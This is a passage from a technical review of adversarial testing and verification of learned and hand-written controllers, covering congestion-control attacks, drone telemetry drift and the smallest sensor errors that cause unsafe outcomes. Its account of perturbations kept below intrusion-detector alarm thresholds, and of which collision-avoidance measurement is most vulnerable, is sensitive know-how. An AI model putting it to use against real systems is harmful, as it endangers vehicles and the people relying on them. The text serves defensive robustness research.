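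The choice of outcome also matters. Rossi's cost formula gives a weight of 0.90 to keeping the promised service level, 0.09 to resources and 0.01 to reconfiguration. With fresh readings, Rossi reconfigured the service roughly 1,500 times per test window and the threshold rule 56 times, but this difference barely affects the formula's result. An operator who finds reconfiguration disruptive would judge the two controllers very differently. Khilji and colleagues recommend reporting such quantities separately instead of adding them into one score.

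### Attacks trained on the outcome

An attacker can also target the outcome directly. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, trained an adversary to reduce the share of available bandwidth used by a congestion controller, the program that decides how fast a computer sends data over a network. The adversary could falsify one measurement, the shortest round-trip time of a packet, by up to 5% or up to 50% of its true value.

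The first version of the adversary showed why the outcome needs a careful definition. It tried to both lower bandwidth use and increase delay, but a controller that sends less data also tends to cause less delay. Some controllers had lower bandwidth use and shorter delays, which isn't clearly damage. The revised adversary had to reduce bandwidth use while keeping delay at or above its normal level.

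| Controller | Type | Bandwidth used, no attack | Changes up to 5% | Changes up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Learned | 81.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% |
| Canopy | Learned | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| BBR | Hand-written | 81.5% | 76.9% | 66.8% |
| TCP Vegas | Hand-written | 70.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% |

Under the 5% attack, only BBR lost more than one percentage point. Under the 50% attack, both learned controllers lost less than the hand-written ones. TCP Vegas also had slightly shorter delays under the 50% attack, so part of its loss may come from the ordinary trade-off between speed and delay.

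*CCLab* describes this test as a diagnostic, not a model of a realistic attacker, who would need access to the controller's internal measurements. A second test left the measurements unchanged and varied the network's real bandwidth. The two learned controllers again lost less (7% and 12%) than four hand-written ones (17% to 30%), though two is a small sample and Canopy was built for robustness.

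The learned controllers also changed their sending limits far more sharply than the others. On one set of hostile network conditions, their average adjustment was about seven times as large as that of the most changeable hand-written controller. Their losses were small despite these large changes, because they were following the bandwidth as it rose and fell. A test that counted changed decisions would have ranked them the least robust.

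Harm can accumulate, as it did for TCP LP, which lost the most. The adversary made the bandwidth rise and fall in repeated bursts. Each burst left some packets waiting in a queue, but too few to trigger the controller's congestion response. After several bursts the accumulated delay crossed the threshold, and the controller cut its sending limit sharply, even when bandwidth was available.

Small errors can accumulate in a similar way in drones. In *SLEIGHT*, Asif, Veksler and colleagues (2026) argue that many earlier tests missed the effects of feedback during flight because they replayed recorded data. They studied limited, physically plausible changes to navigation telemetry during flight, with intrusion detectors running. The changes made the drone drift gradually and moved its landing point by up to about 11 m in single-drone tests. No-alarm rates stayed above 90%, even against detectors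 that also monitor the drone's controller and motors.

Asif and colleagues point out that changes can stay below an alarm threshold at every step and still add up to a safety risk. The slow drift in the tank's level adds up in the same way, so the tank's alarm checks the water balance over a whole hour.

### The largest error a controller tolerates

Testers usually choose ε first and then see what fails. They can instead start with an outcome they want to prevent and find the smallest error that causes it. Setting ε to that size gives it an operational meaning, because any smaller error is tolerable.

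Suppose a position error of more than 30 m is unsafe for the vehicle. The largest constant velocity error it can tolerate depends on whether it can correct its position and on how long it drives.

| Situation | Largest velocity error | ε after z-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Dead reckoning for 300 s | 0.1 m/s | 0.05 |
| Dead reckoning for 600 s | 0.05 m/s | 0.025 |
| Satellite correction of 10% a second, any duration | 3 m/s | 1.5 |

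A bound of 0.1 is twice what the vehicle can tolerate during a five-minute loss of signal, but only a fifteenth of what it can tolerate with the signal available.

Neural controllers rarely allow such a simple formula. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata et al., 2024) uses a search instead. From a given starting state, the algorithm uses a verification tool to find the smallest reading error that would cause each action the controller could take. It then simulates the resulting states and repeats the process, always extending the branch that needs the least error, until it reaches an unsafe state.

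The size of an attack is the largest error it needs at any single step. Suppose only two routes lead to a crash. The first needs errors of 0.01 and then 0.05, so its size is 0.05. The second needs an error of 0.03 twice, so its size is 0.03. The controller therefore tolerates any error below 0.03, even though the first route starts with an error of 0.01.

Krish and colleagues applied the method to four simulated systems, measuring errors as a share of each channel's range.

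| System | Unsafe outcome | Smallest error that caused it | As ε on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Misses the landing pad | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Comes within 500 feet of another aircraft | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Pole tips over or cart leaves the track | 1.6% | 0.016 |
| Formation flying | Comes within 150 feet of the lead aircraft | 7.2% | 0.072 |

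All four systems can fail at errors smaller than ε = 0.1. For collision avoidance, the critical error is about 385 feet in the distance to the other aircraft combined with about 2.3° in each of two angles.

An error at a single step did not cause an unsafe outcome in any of the experiments. In the two aircraft systems, most unsafe flights needed errors on more than three-quarters of the steps. A tester who examines decisions one at a time could easily miss such failures.

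Krish and colleagues also compared their result for the balanced pole with three existing attacks. An attack trained to minimise the controller's total reward first succeeded at an error of 1.65%, almost exactly the proven minimum. Two attacks that force a wrong action at selected moments first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%. A tester who used only those two at ε = 0.1 would have found no failures in a controller that can fail at 0.016. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these two attacks, because their designers wanted to disturb as few steps as possible. But it supports the suspicion that FGSM did little harm to DeepRM partly because its perturbations weren't chosen to cause harm.

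The guarantee applies only to one starting state and a fixed number of steps (15 for the pole), so a different start or a longer run may fail at a smaller error. The method also needs a controller with a short list of possible actions. When Krish and colleagues fed the false readings from formation flying to a version with continuous steering, the aircraft came close to each other but never collided.

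Other methods relax some of these limits. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines a controller's tolerance as the largest set of deviations under which it always meets a stated requirement. The deviations can include sensor errors, wind or a change in a vehicle's mass, and the requirement can involve time, such as stopping within three seconds. Each run gets a score for how far it stays within the requirement, and a negative score means a violation. For example, if the tank must stay below 4.5 m and its highest level in a run is 4.2 m, the score is 0.3. Computing the whole set of tolerated deviations is impractical, so the method searches for small deviations that make the score negative. This search can find violations, but it can't prove that a controller is safe.

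*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) fixes the size of the error and calculates every starting state from which some sequence of errors could lead to failure. All other starting states are safe for the period analysed. When a neural controller is too complex for an exact calculation, the method puts a box around the controller's possible outputs. The guarantee remains valid, but the calculation may label some safe states unsafe. A tester can repeat the calculation with larger errors until the normal starting state is no longer labelled safe.

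*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) certifies a lower bound on a controller's expected return under altered readings. This is also a guarantee about outcomes, but an average can remain high even if a few runs end in a crash.

An engineer still has to compare the tolerated error with the errors that real sensors make. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) makes this comparison for learned control of radio networks. A monitor keeps the system safe whether or not the learned controller runs, but the controller cannot run above a certain level of measurement noise. Sensor errors may also vary with the situation. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore estimates a separate error limit for each region of a system's states, which makes the safety analysis less pessimistic than one that uses the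 worst limit everywhere.

An intruder can exceed a sensor's normal error, but the amount of error the system tolerates in each channel can still show which one most needs protection. In the collision-avoidance system, Krish and colleagues found that a 1.4% error in the direction to the other aircraft could cause a collision by itself. The other aircraft's heading had to be wrong by 2.3%, and the distance by more than 10%. An engineer who can secure only one of these measurements should choose the direction.
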